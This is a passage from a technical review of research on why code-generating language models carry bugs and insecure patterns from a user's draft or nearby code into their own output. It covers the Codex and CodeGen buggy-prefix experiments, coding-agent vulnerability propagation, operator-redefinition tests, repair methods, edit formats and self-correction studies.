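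Accuracy fell consistently for both models. When the prompt contained at least one line of the correct solution, Codex used the planted loop in 32% to 61% of its programs and the planted print statement in 26% to 44%. It seldom copied the whole flawed function. In a variant where the planted lines joined the inputs into a string and returned it, Codex reproduced the function exactly in 7% to 12% of cases but wrote its last line in 26% to 46%. Renaming the flawed function made almost no difference.

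Codex built pieces of nearby code into its own solutions. These pieces were not always harmful, and between 3% and 11% of its outputs were correct programs that used the planted loop. This behavior is close to what programmers want from a tool that adapts to their code, but it went wrong here because the nearby code was a bad source.

### Tests on newer models

The early Codex and CodeGen models were not trained to follow instructions. If imitation came only from next-token prediction, later training might have removed it. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that newer models still carry over faults from existing code, and some also distinguish copying from a general loss of quality.

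In *Comment Traps*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested the coding assistants GitHub Copilot and Cursor, each with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They cut a defective passage out of each of 1,000 Python files, put it back nearby as a comment, and had the assistant fill the gap. The comment raised the number of defective completions by 21% to 25% on average, depending on the assistant and model. In the worst case, the number rose from 416 to 658. Commented-out code without a defect did less harm.

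Defects also increased when the researchers deleted the second half of each comment. Huang and colleagues conclude that the assistants reason their way to the rest of the defect rather than copy it. But the assistants may have predicted the second half of the passage from the first, which is often easy to do. They may also have seen the passages in training, since the files came from public repositories. The researchers looked only for the defect they had put in the comment, so their counts can't show whether quality fell more widely.

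Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, did test for a wider fall in quality. They studied coding agents, models that can search a project, edit its files and run commands. Each agent got the same task in two versions of a project, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere was secure. In 20 tasks from real C and C++ projects, the share of working, secure solutions was on average 35.4 percentage points lower with the insecure code. GPT-5.6 Sol's share fell from 91.0% to 42.0%. In 96 tasks that asked for a new web application, the average difference was 7.8 points, even though the agent did not need the neighbouring applications.

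For the web tasks, they also gave the agents neighbouring applications whose flaws belonged to classes that did not apply to the new application. If insecure code made the agents careless in general, the new application should still have been less secure. Its security changed only slightly and in no consistent direction, although the prompt told the agents to follow the existing structure and style. In a further test with one class of flaw at a time, the agents mainly added flaws of that class. These results are the best evidence that current agents pick up particular patterns rather than match a general level of quality. However, they concern only security, and the applications were synthetic.

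Untidy code doesn't seem to make agents' work fail either. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi, 2026) compared pairs of repositories that behaved identically but differed in how clean their code was. Over 660 trials with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, cleanliness did not change the pass rate. In the cleaner repositories, the agent used 7% to 8% fewer tokens and revisited files 34% less often. Since the untidy code worked, copying its patterns would not necessarily break anything. The pass rate also doesn't measure whether the agent's own code became untidy.

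Agents copy patterns even when the alternative is equally good. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave four agents choices between two correct options, such as returning an identifier as a number or as a string. Without relevant examples, the agents nearly always made the same choice. When all the existing code did the opposite, they followed it in 359 of 360 trials, though they were partly following instructions, because the prompt asked them to follow the project's conventions. They also copied selectively, adopting the pattern 96% of the time when it appeared in three files that handled the same kind of data as the new code, but only 4% of the time when the three files handled a neighbouring kind.

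### Why instructions now work better

Zhu and colleagues reversed this behaviour with a one-sentence instruction. When all the existing code used one option, they told two of the agents to use the other and stated that this instruction took precedence. The agents complied and passed the tests in 59 of 60 trials, compared with none of 60 without guidance. This effect was much larger than the comment's effect on Codex. Training to follow instructions probably explains part of the difference, but the instruction was also easier to follow because it specified exactly what to write, whereas Codex was only asked for correct code.

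General warnings have mixed results. Sun and colleagues tested two: one told agents to "be careful when using existing code" and not to bring in bugs from it, and the other was a general reminder about security. Both narrowed the gap in the C and C++ tasks but left 11 to 32 points of it. In the web tasks, the warning to be careful also reduced the benefit of secure neighbours compared with an instruction to follow the existing style. The agents seem to have relied less on all existing code, whether or not it was secure.

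Huang and colleagues told the assistants not to refer to the commented-out code, and defects fell by 5% to 22%. These percentages understate the instruction's effect, because many of the defects would have appeared without the commented-out code. Copilot with GPT-4o produced 394 defects without that code, 567 with it, and 471 when the instruction was added, so the instruction removed more than half of the extra defects. For Cursor with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it removed less than a quarter. For Cursor with GPT-4o, it reduced defects to below the number produced without the commented-out code.

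Newer agents also provide the evidence missing from the second part of the Codex misalignment test. Sun and colleagues asked three agents to review insecure code they had just written, and the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. When asked separately why they had written it that way, they cited similarly flawed code elsewhere in the project in 76.5% of cases. These explanations may not describe what caused the choice, but the reviews show that the agents can often recognise the flaw. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) reports a similar mismatch, in which models often write the buggy version of a line although the fixed version scores higher on some measures of probability.

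Imitation of quality does not fully explain why a single reversed operator brought models' scores close to zero. The careless programmers in the invented example still get 70% of their functions right, so imitating them would lower a model's score but would probably not bring it close to zero. In the summing function with `-=`, a model that had noticed nothing wrong with the prompt would also write the usual ending, `return total`, because a careful programmer would write that line after a correct loop.

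## The view that models do not react to the changed operator

On the non-reaction view, a wrong operator does not change the model's completion, while on the imitation view it makes the completion worse. Correcting the operator afterwards, without editing the completion, can distinguish the two views, because a completion that the error had not affected should then work. When Dinh and colleagues did this, they recovered most of the lost successes for reversed operators but almost none for people's real mistakes.

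### Why the usual ending is a good prediction

An operator is often a weak predictor of the code that follows it. Programmers usually return the variable after a loop, whether the loop adds to it or subtracts from it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that `return total` follows 80% of the adding loops in the training files and 78% of the subtracting ones. A model that has learned these frequencies well will write the same ending for both.

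Only the docstring shows that the subtracting loop is a mistake, and a model rarely encounters a docstring and a loop that contradict each other so plainly. A model could therefore fail to react to the changed operator even if it predicts well and its training data contains no carelessly written code.

### The most common completion

Dinh and colleagues looked at the buggy-HumanEval cases in which CodeGen-2B succeeded with the reference prefix and failed with the faulty one. For each case, they compared the most common completions of the two prefixes. These were the same in 90% of cases, and such matches occurred in 93% of the problems that had at least one failure. Dinh and colleagues suggest that the model is insensitive to small changes in code or falls back on common patterns from its training data.

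One of their examples is `has_close_elements`, which must return True if any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. Without its type annotations and with shorter variable names, the faulty prefix is:

```python
def has_close_elements(numbers, threshold):
    for i, a in enumerate(numbers):
        for j, b in enumerate(numbers):
            if i == j:
                distance = abs(a - b)
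```

The loops go through every pair of positions in the list. The reference prefix has `!=` in the fourth line, so it measures the distance only between numbers at different positions. With `==`, the function compares each number with itself. The dominant completion was the same for both prefixes:

```python
                if distance < threshold:
                    return True
    return False
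```

The distance from a number to itself is 0, so with a positive threshold the faulty program returns True for every non-empty list. An example in the docstring gives False for [1.0, 2.0, 3.0] with a threshold of 0.5. The program still passes four of the seven tests, because the right answer in those four is True.

CodeGen-2B did react to the same operator when the prefix ended one line earlier, right after `if i == j:`. In a completion that Dinh and colleagues print as a success, it wrote `continue`, which skips to the next pair, and then compared the numbers outside the branch, producing a correct program. It could have made the same repair with the longer prefix by writing `continue` below the line that computes the distance. But after that line, the obvious next step is to compare the distance with the threshold, whatever the condition above it.

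The 90% figure shows less than it may seem to, because it covers only the most common completion, which can stay the same while its share of the samples falls from, say, 60 in 100 to 40. Completions are also more likely to match when the function is cut off near its end, since little is left to write. Where the most common completions differed, Dinh and colleagues found that the fault had often made the prefix much harder to complete correctly, as in `below_zero`. In such cases, the model may have reacted to the fault and still failed.

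### Moving the completion to the correct prefix

A second test used all the completions. Dinh and colleagues let the model continue from the faulty prefix, then replaced that prefix with the reference prefix and ran the resulting program. The pass@1 scores on buggy-HumanEval, in %, were:

| Prefix the model continued | Prefix in the tested program | CodeGen-350M | CodeGen-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Reference | 43.0 | 54.9 |
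| Faulty | Faulty | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| Faulty | Reference | 31.6 | 40.8 |

Correcting one operator after the model had finished raised CodeGen-2B's score from 3.1 to 40.8. Its total loss of 51.8 points therefore splits into two parts:

54.9 − 40.8 = 14.1 points from changes in the completions

40.8 − 3.1 = 37.7 points from the fault left in place

The fault left in place accounts for 73% of the loss. The share is also 73% for CodeGen-350M, where the fault accounts for 30.9 points and the rest of the loss is 11.4 points.

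The scores also limit how many completions can be of each kind. In the summing function from earlier, a completion can work with the correct operator, with the wrong one, with both or with neither:

| Completion | After `+=` | After `-=` |
|---|---|---|
| `return total` | works | fails |
| `return -total` | fails | works |
| `return sum(numbers)` | works | works |
| `return abs(total)` | fails | fails |

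Of the completions that CodeGen-2B wrote from faulty prefixes, 40.8% worked with the correct operator and 3.1% worked with the wrong one. Since at most 3.1% can have worked with both, between 37.7% and 40.8% worked only with the correct operator. The model wrote these completions, such as `return total`, as though the operator in the prefix were correct.

By the same arithmetic, between 56.1% and 59.2% of the completions worked with neither operator. Most of these failures probably have nothing to do with the changed operator, since 45.1% of the completions from reference prefixes failed too. The remaining 11 to 14 points could come from a general fall in quality, as the imitation view predicts, or from failed attempts to compensate, such as `return abs(total)`.

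The split into 14.1 and 37.7 points depends on the order of the steps, but in either order most of the loss comes from the fault left in place. A completion that compensates for the fault, such as `return -total`, fails after the correct operator, so it adds to the 14.1 points. One could instead attach the completions from the reference prefix to the faulty one. Dinh and colleagues do not report that score, but it would probably be close to zero, because the benchmark keeps only operator changes that break the reference completion. The fault left in place would then account for nearly all of the 54.9 points, and the changed completions would recover about 3.

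"Does not react" is still too strong. CodeGen-2B kept 74% of its successes in the swap test, so the reversed operator eliminated about a quarter of them, even after the experimenters had corrected the operator. The test also can't show why the other completions stayed the same. A model that detected the error but had no natural place to correct it would score the same as one that detected nothing.

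### The different result for real mistakes

On buggy-FixEval, the benchmark of real contest submissions, the same test gave nearly the opposite result. Moving the completions CodeGen-2B wrote for the faulty prefix onto the reference prefix raised its score only from 4.3 to 4.6, compared with 37.8 when the model continues the reference prefix itself. By the same subtraction, changed completions account for 33.2 points of the loss and the fault left in the prefix for 0.3. The smaller model's score rose only from 2.4 to 2.5.

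Dinh and colleagues read both sets of scores as a sign that the models fail to react. That conclusion doesn't follow from the buggy-FixEval scores, because if the models had written their usual completions, correcting the first half should have fixed many of the programs. The 90% finding comes from buggy-HumanEval alone, so it doesn't support the conclusion for buggy-FixEval either.

Some mistakes in buggy-FixEval look like reversed operators. In one problem, the program must read a noun and print its plural, adding "es" if the noun ends in "s" and "s" otherwise. The rejected submission stores the noun in a variable called `s` and compares its last letter with `s`, the whole noun, instead of the letter `"s"`, so it prints "buss" for "bus". The second half of the accepted submission is also the natural ending for the faulty first half, so a model that wrote it would pass once the quotation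 marks were added. The score of 4.6 means that few completions were rescued this way.

The way the pairs were made may explain part of this. Reversing an operator leaves all names and lines in place, but two submissions by the same person can also differ in their variable names or indentation. Dinh and colleagues removed pairs that differed only in names, but a programmer can fix a mistake and rename a variable in the same revision. If the rejected half stores the input in `n` and the accepted half stores it in `N`, a completion that prints `n` will crash when it follows the accepted half. Dinh and colleagues also cut each submission at its own midpoint, so the two halves may stop at different steps, and the completion may then repeat or skip a line. Such failures would not show whether the model had detected the mistake.

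The selection of cases may also matter. Dinh and colleagues dropped 141 pairs in which the faulty half contained no branches, loops or output, because a model could ignore such a half when completing the program. In the cases they kept, the code after the cut has to fit more closely with the code before it. A real mistake may also lead a model to use a different, wrong method, which would be a genuine reaction to the faulty code. A technical slip in joining the texts is also possible, because the moved completions scored nearly the same as the unmoved ones for both models. Dinh and colleagues do not report the errors that the joined programs produced, which would help to decide between these explanations.

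So the evidence for non-reaction is good for reversed operators in short functions, and there is little of it for the mistakes people make.

### Too little sensitivity and too much

Research on model robustness has mostly studied the opposite fault, in which a small change to the input should make no difference but leads the model to a wrong answer. Such inputs are called adversarial examples. For code, the change might be a renamed variable or a loop rewritten in an equivalent form. Dinh and colleagues call their problem the dual of this one, because a reversed operator should change the model's output and often doesn't.

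Models that miss a changed operator can also make mistakes after edits that preserve a program's behaviour. *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025) describes a test in which models predicted the output of programs before and after such edits, which included swapping the two branches of a condition and unrolling a loop. Gemini 3's score fell by 47.6 points under one kind of edit and by 52.4 under another. Making models more sensitive to every change would therefore not solve the problem, because the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. Unrolling a loop rewrites several lines without affecting the result, while replacing `==` with `!=` changes one character and can reverse every answer.

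### Swapped function names

If models fall back on common patterns, they should also do so when the prompt openly changes what a familiar name means. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, tested this with a line that Python allows:

```python
len, print = print, len
```

Normally `len` gives the length of a list and `print` displays a value. This line swaps the two names, so a function that displays the length of `x` must call `len(print(x))` instead of the usual `print(len(x))`.

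The researchers took 1,000 functions from public Python projects and put a swap of this kind above each one. They computed the probability that each model gave to two versions of the function's body, the original and one with the names exchanged to match the swap. Every model, including GPT-3, Codex and CodeGen, gave the original body a higher probability every time, although the swap had made it wrong. The gap was wider for larger models in the GPT-3 and OPT families, but size made little difference for CodeGen.

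This is a severe test because the original bodies came from GitHub, where the models may have seen them in training, and hardly anyone writes `len(print(x))`. A single line at the top had to outweigh a very large difference in how common the two versions are. The chat models of the time also did badly on an easier version, in which Miceli-Barone and colleagues showed them both programs and asked which was correct. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were right less than 4% of the time and two Claude models 10% to 18% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice.

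The name swap is a valid instruction that the rest of the program must follow, while the reversed operator is a mistake that the docstring contradicts. In both tests, though, a small piece of text calls for an unusual continuation and the models favour the usual one. The output format can't be the reason here, since a correct body was always available.

### Operators with new meanings

Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, applied the same idea to operators and newer models. They gave each model a program in a small C-like language, along with formal rules stating what every symbol does, and asked for the final value of each variable. In one version, the rules swap the meanings of familiar operators, so that `+` subtracts and `-` adds. In another, symbols from an ancient script replace the operators and keywords, so the model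 can learn their meanings only from the rules.

The second version works as a control. Both versions require the model to consult the rules, but only the exchanged operators have a familiar meaning that gets in the way. The scores on 162 short human-written programs, in %, with the rules in one of two notations, were:

| Model | Ordinary meanings | Exchanged meanings | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
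| GPT-4o-mini, writing out its steps | 78 | 2 | 38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, writing out its steps | 75 | 3 | 56 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 41 | 84 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 71 | 82 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99 | 79 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 97 | 94 |

Llama 3.3 could follow the supplied rules in more than half of the programs when the symbols were new to it, but in almost none when they were familiar, which is strong evidence of habit. Writing out the steps raised its score with ordinary meanings from 29 to 75 but did not help when the meanings were exchanged. The last four models in the table, which developers trained to reason before answering, did much better, and the exchange hardly lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score. The notation mattered a great deal for some of these models, and QwQ scored 7 with exchanged meanings when the rules were in the other notation.

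Even the best models had the problem again on longer programs. On machine-generated programs with a median length of 794 lines, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69 with ordinary meanings and 26 or 39, depending on the notation, with exchanged ones. GPT-5-mini's scores fell from 51 or 55 to 14 or 17. The models may have reverted to the ordinary meanings only occasionally. A run of one of these programs typically makes 86 assignments, so a model that made independent errors on 1% of them would get only about 42% (0.99⁸⁶) of the programs right.

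A simpler task from the same research group seems at first to contradict this. In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) asked open models only whether a program would run without an error and, if not, which rule it broke. On the human-written programs, exchanging the operators lowered accuracy by a median of 19 points, but the control, which used unfamiliar symbols, was now harder and lowered it by 32.

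The design of the task probably explains the reversal. One program in six was valid, and the others each contained one of five errors, such as a `break` outside a loop or a division by zero. The exchange swaps `*` with `/` but leaves `break`, `continue` and the remainder operator `%` alone, so division by zero is the only error that depends on the exchange. A model that kept to the ordinary meanings and made no other mistakes would misjudge roughly the sixth of the programs with that error and score about 83%. The three strongest models fell from between 97% and 99% to between 71% and 81%. Marinov and colleagues also found that accuracy on division by zero dropped under the exchange. We would therefore expect the smaller drop if the models largely ignored the new meaning of division.

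### Whether newer models follow the prompt or habit

Some of the newest models nearly always follow a new meaning that the prompt states plainly. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, gave three models 1,244 questions in which the prompt redefines a word. GPT-6 Astra followed the redefinition in 99.8% of them, GPT-5.6 Terra in 95.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, also a 2026 model, in only 63.0%. Without the redefinition, the two GPT models used the ordinary meaning about 98% of the time, so they were responding to the stated definition.

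Capable models still sometimes revert to the usual meaning of a redefined symbol in formal notation. *When Models Ignore Definitions* (Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues, 2026) included seven questions with redefined operators or logic gates in a small test. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Pro each got six right, and Gemini 3 Pro got five. One question defined AB, which normally means "A and B", as "A or B", and asked for a simpler form of "AB or (not A)B". Under that definition the expression is always true. GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro answered B, which is correct only for the usual meaning. Seven questions are far too few to rank the models.

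The form of the rule may matter as well as its content. *Code over Words* (2026) describes tests based on a puzzle game in which the player can change the rules, for instance to make lava safe. Larger models sometimes did worse than smaller ones when reasoning about such rules in ordinary language, but expressing the rules as executable code reversed the trend.

A faulty draft gives a model less information than any of these prompts, because the model has to work out that `-=` is wrong from the mismatch between the description and the code. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, studied a roughly similar conflict in plain English, using Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and 870 pairs of words. For example, a prompt might say to read "letter" as "mouse" and then ask the model to complete "The cat chased the tiny gray". With instructions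 of this kind, the average probability of the substitute word rose from 0% to 59%. But a single ordinary sentence between the instruction and the text to complete, such as "The mouse eats crumbs", switched the preference back to the usual word.

An odd sentence such as "The letter eats crumbs", with no instruction before it, barely changed the model's predictions, much as one strange operator affected CodeGen's. The reversal after an ordinary sentence is more worrying for code, because a docstring is also a statement at the top of the prompt, before every line of the user's draft. However, both results come from one fairly small model completing English sentences, and the models that follow redefinitions almost perfectly have not been given the same test.

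## The view that the output format prevents the correction

A programmer who notices a wrong `-=` can change one character, but a model doing plain continuation can only add code after the faulty line. On the format view, the operator-change test mostly measures this restriction, because even a model that detected the fault would have to work around it with code that ordinary programs almost never contain. Dinh and colleagues partly agree. They list difficulty working around the fault as the second common reason for failure, after not reacting to it, and suggest that the necessary code is rare in high-quality programs.

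If the view is right, models should correct many more faults once they can change existing lines.

### Repairs that only add code

Some faults leave room for compensation, such as `return -total` in the summing function. Where they don't, Python still allows a way out, because a second definition of a function replaces the first:

```python
def add_up(numbers):
    total = 0
    for x in numbers: total -= x
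    return total

def add_up(numbers):
    return sum(numbers)
```

Any later call to `add_up` uses the second version, so the program is correct. Dinh and colleagues mention this option for `below_zero`, but say it departs drastically from common code and so may be very difficult for a model.

The model is unlikely to restart the function because it picks one token at a time, and the probabilities of the steps multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it assigns a 5% chance to ending the function at this point and then a 2% chance to starting a new one with the same name. The probability of restarting is then 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.1%, before the model has written any of the solution. The software that trims the output may also remove the new function by cutting the text at its `def`, as it did in the Codex experiments.

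Models do sometimes succeed when a common piece of code happens to fix the fault. An example is CodeGen-2B's success with `continue`, mentioned earlier, where its completion starts on the fifth line:

```python
def has_close_elements(numbers, threshold):
    for i, a in enumerate(numbers):
        for j, b in enumerate(numbers):
            if i == j:
                continue
            if abs(a - b) < threshold:
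                return True
    return False
```

Dinh and colleagues present this as a sign that models can adapt to a potential bug. But `continue` is also what many programmers would write after `if i == j:` in a loop like this, so the model may have produced the usual code after that condition without detecting any conflict with the docstring.

The effect of the fault's position also fits the format view. CodeGen-2B did poorly with faulty prefixes overall, but relatively well when the changed operator was on or near the last line. A fault near the end has affected less of the surrounding code, so more of the possible continuations can still compensate for it.

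### Three methods that lift the restriction

Dinh and colleagues tried three methods that let the final program differ from the faulty prefix. None required further training of the code model.

Removal-then-completion deletes the code and has the model start again from the description. This removes the fault but also the correct lines. The resulting prompt is the same as the no-prefix prompt in the main experiment.

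In rewriting-then-completion, they tried to repair the prefix before the model continued it. The repair starts by looking for the line that a language model finds most surprising. For every token in the prefix, the software takes the probability of the model's favourite token at that place and subtracts the probability of the token that is actually there:

score = p(most probable token) − p(actual token)

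In Dinh and colleagues' illustration, a model gives `!=` a probability of 0.95 and `==` a probability of 0.01, so the `==` in the prefix scores the difference, 0.94. A token scores 0 if the model gives it the highest probability. Each line takes the highest score among its tokens, and the software removes the line with the highest score overall. InCoder-6B, an infilling model, then writes a replacement, and the code model continues from the new prefix.

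The replacement need not restore the original line. In one successful case, InCoder replaced `if i == j:` with this:

```python
            if i != j and abs(a - b) < threshold:
```

The new line does the same thing as three lines in the reference solution, and the code model only had to add the two return statements.

In completion-then-rewriting, the order is reversed. The code model continues the faulty prefix as usual, and a separate repair model called RealiT then edits the finished program. RealiT specialises in misused variables, wrong constants and wrong operators. Dinh and colleagues show it at work on a function that compares two strings of 0s and 1s and should return 1 wherever they differ. With other variable names and a slightly rearranged ending, it is:

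```python
def string_xor(first, second):
    def xor(p, q):
        if p != q:
            return '0'
        return '1'
    digits = [xor(p, q) for p, q in zip(first, second)]
    return ''.join(digits)
```

The prefix ended after `return '0'` and contained a `!=` that should have been `==`. The code model completed the function as if the prefix were correct, so given `010` and `110`, the function returns `011` instead of `100`. RealiT changed the `!=` back to `==`, which fixed the function.

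### What the methods gained

On buggy-HumanEval, the pass@1 scores in % were:

| Method | CodeGen-350M | CodeGen-2B | CodeGen-16B | InCoder-1B | InCoder-6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain completion | 0.7 | 3.1 | 4.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Removal-then-completion | 4.7 | 9.3 | 20.2 | 3.9 | 6.9 |
| Rewriting-then-completion | 14.1 | 24.9 | 24.3 | 9.1 | 16.4 |
| Completion-then-rewriting | 22.5 | 23.6 | 24.1 | 22.7 | 25.2 |
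| Reference prefix, for comparison | 43.0 | 54.9 | 68.9 | 41.1 | 50.6 |

On buggy-FixEval, which uses people's real mistakes, they were:

| Method | CodeGen-350M | CodeGen-2B | CodeGen-16B | InCoder-1B | InCoder-6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain completion | 2.4 | 4.3 | 8.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Removal-then-completion | 3.3 | 8.6 | 17.6 | 2.9 | 6.4 |
| Rewriting-then-completion | 2.4 | 7.2 | 9.7 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
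| Completion-then-rewriting | 2.3 | 4.7 | 7.7 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Reference prefix, for comparison | 27.6 | 37.8 | 49.4 | 24.1 | 32.3 |

Repairing the code works best for reversed operators, while deleting it works best for real mistakes. Dinh and colleagues explain that a real submission may contain several bugs, that its bugs are subtler than a changed operator, and that the differences between two submissions may include edits that fix nothing. The search for the suspicious line also does worse on real mistakes, finding the right line in about 53% of the buggy-FixEval cases, compared with about 82% of the buggy-HumanEval cases.

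The swap test described earlier suggests another reason why repairing the finished program fails on buggy-FixEval. In that test, CodeGen-2B scored 40.8% on buggy-HumanEval and 4.6% on buggy-FixEval, which is roughly the most a repair model can achieve if it only corrects the prefix. RealiT reached 23.6% and 4.7%. So it had almost nothing to gain on buggy-FixEval unless it also rewrote what the code model had added.

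Completion-then-rewriting therefore depends on the code model not reacting to the fault, because restoring the operator fixes the usual completion but may not fix a failed attempt to compensate for the fault. Dinh and colleagues noticed that the method did better with longer prefixes, and suspect that the extra code keeps the model closer to the usual completion.

All the methods score far below the reference prefix, for different reasons. Removal discards a partial solution that is correct except for one operator. Rewriting can choose the wrong line or write a bad replacement, and bad replacements seem to lower scores more. When Dinh and colleagues used the reference prefix to identify the changed line, CodeGen-2B's score on buggy-HumanEval rose only from 24.9 to 29.6, still 25.3 points below the reference score. Completion-then-rewriting is limited by the repair model, and it scores between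 22.5 and 25.2 for all five code models, although their reference scores range from 41.1 to 68.9. The two rewriting methods also break some correct prefixes.

The gain from removal grows quickly with model size. Rewriting the suspicious line scores three times as high as starting again for CodeGen-350M, but only 4.1 points higher for CodeGen-16B. Current models can solve nearly every HumanEval problem from its description, so they lose little by discarding a short draft. Discarding the user's code is much worse when the draft is long or contains decisions that the description doesn't mention.

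These results only partly support the view that the output format prevents the correction. Changing the prefix recovered a good share of the lost successes on buggy-HumanEval, so the restriction matters. But the experimenters' software, rather than the code model, initiated the change, and in the rewriting methods it also selected the location or called another model. None of the methods shows that a code model would have corrected the operator if the format had allowed it.

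### Asking for the whole function

A chat request gives the model that freedom. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) gave six current models short Python and Java programs, many based on HumanEval, and asked whether each program met its written requirement. One of the prompts also asked for an explanation and a corrected program. Most of the models were small and cheap, such as GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, and none could run the code.

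With this prompt, the models accepted only 0.8% of the faulty programs. When they rejected one, their corrected version passed the tests 93.1% of the time, and 85.1% of the time on the programs with the most thorough tests. One program was meant to compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers, but it passed the remainder as the wrong argument when it called itself. Claude Haiku traced the call for 35 and 21, found that the function kept calling itself with 14 and 21 forever, and moved the remainder to the other position.

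That result is very different from CodeGen's 3.1% and 4.4%, but the format is only one of the things that changed. These models are several years newer, and the programs were finished. The prompt also asked directly whether the code was correct, which hints at a possible error in a way that a user's request to complete a function does not. The programs come from public collections, so the correct versions may have been in the models' training data.

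Some evidence comes from a base model, where training to follow requests is less of a confounder. HumanEvalFix, introduced in *OctoPack* (2023), gives a model a function with a subtle bug and the unit tests the function should pass, and asks for a fixed version. According to *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, most base models score poorly on this test because it isn't a completion task. But *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (Cheng, Cao et al., 2026) reports that the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B fixed 65.1% of the functions when it could return the whole function, and that further training on editing tasks raised this only to 65.8%. So a fairly small base model can repair many faults when the prompt makes a repair the expected output, although the unit tests give it information that a docstring may not.

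### Proposing edits to existing lines

Rewriting a long file to change one operator is slow and expensive, so many editing tools ask the model for a diff, a description of the changes only. For the function `add_up`, a minimal diff would be:

```diff
@@ -3 +3 @@
-    for x in numbers: total -= x
+    for x in numbers: total += x
```

The top line shows that the change replaces line 3, the minus sign marks the old line, and the plus sign marks the new one. Software then applies the change to the file. This is close to what a programmer does, and the format seems ideal for correcting an operator.

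Cheng and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to answer in different formats and tested them on the same faulty functions. The pass@1 scores on HumanEvalFix, in %, were:

| Output format | Pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Whole program | 65.8 |
| Minimal diff located by line number | 12.4 |
| The same, with line numbers shown in the code | 42.8 |
| Standard diff with three unchanged lines around each change | 39.6 |
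| Minimal diff located by the text around the change | 52.2 |
| Diff located by text, with at least three unchanged lines | 65.9 |
| Diff that rewrites a whole function | 67.6 |

The score varied from 12.4 to 67.6 even though the model, the training examples and the faults stayed the same. This is the clearest measurement of how much the output format can matter. However, the format view's explanation for plain continuation does not apply here, because a direct correction was available in every row. The models failed with line numbers because they miscounted, and an edit in the wrong place damages the program even if the new line is right. Printing the numbers next to the code raised the minimal diff's score a lot, but it remained well below the score for writing out the whole program.

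Diffs can also fail when the software can't find the place to change. Cheng and colleagues saw this with the text-located format when the model quoted too little surrounding code to identify a single place. According to *Diffs vs. Whole Files* (2026), comparisons by the coding tool Aider show that diffs save tokens but more often produce edits that the software can't apply, especially with weaker models. In the paper's own experiments on apps written in Dart, a model trained to produce edits did much worse than one trained to write the whole file. A low score with an editing tool therefore doesn't show that the model missed the fault, and one would have to read the failed edits to find out.

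### Errors in the user's text and in the model's own

Besides giving the model freedom to edit, a chat format moves the faulty code into the user's message, as something to respond to. In plain continuation, the code is the start of the text that the model itself is writing. Several experiments suggest that models correct the same error more readily in the user's text than in their own.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors in both positions. In the simplest case, the question is what 1 + 1 makes, and the prompt continues with "The answer is 3." Either the user's message contains this wrong answer and the model replies to it, or Tsui inserts it at the start of the model's own reply and lets the model go on. A model that corrects the user but not itself can't be failing for lack of knowledge. Tsui measures the difference as a "blind spot":

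blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

The blind spot is 0 if the model recovers from errors in its own text as often as from the user's, and 1 if it never recovers from its own. On the simplest questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 99.7% of the time when the error was the user's and 42.7% of the time when the error was its own, so its blind spot was 1 − 0.427/0.997, or 57%. The average for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5% across simple questions and two sets of mathematical problems.

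Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Qwen3-32B's accuracy after an error in its own text was 4.5% in its ordinary mode, 79.3% in that mode with "Wait" added, and 89.4% in its reasoning mode. Tsui found that reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and attributes this to their training texts, which contain many corrections introduced by words such as "wait" and "however". Such words hardly ever appear in the usual examples for instruction tuning. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports that reasoning models often reach a correct answer after experimenters insert an error into their reasoning.

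Tsui measured the 64.5% on inserted errors that the models might never have made, so it does not estimate how often models miss their own mistakes in practice. Moving a real mistake into a user's message usually did not help. Models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of the mistakes there that models had made and left uncorrected.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) used a similar design in *The Self-Correction Illusion*. The model's earlier reasoning contained a wrong statement, and every prompt asked the model to check its work. Some prompts also included an exact copy of the statement in a user's message, a tool's output or a block labelled as memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, putting the copy in the most effective of these positions significantly increased how often the model named and rejected the error, by 23 to 93 percentage points. For example, GPT-4o did so in 40% of the math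 problems without the copy and in 90% with the copy in a user's message.

Each combination had only 30 problems, and the copy also means that the statement appears twice. In a follow-up with one model, part of the increase came from setting the statement apart with brackets or tags. More importantly, the answers did not become more accurate. They had often been correct already without mentioning the error, and the new position mainly led to more answers that pointed it out. That still helps someone reading a code suggestion, who could easily overlook a silent correction.

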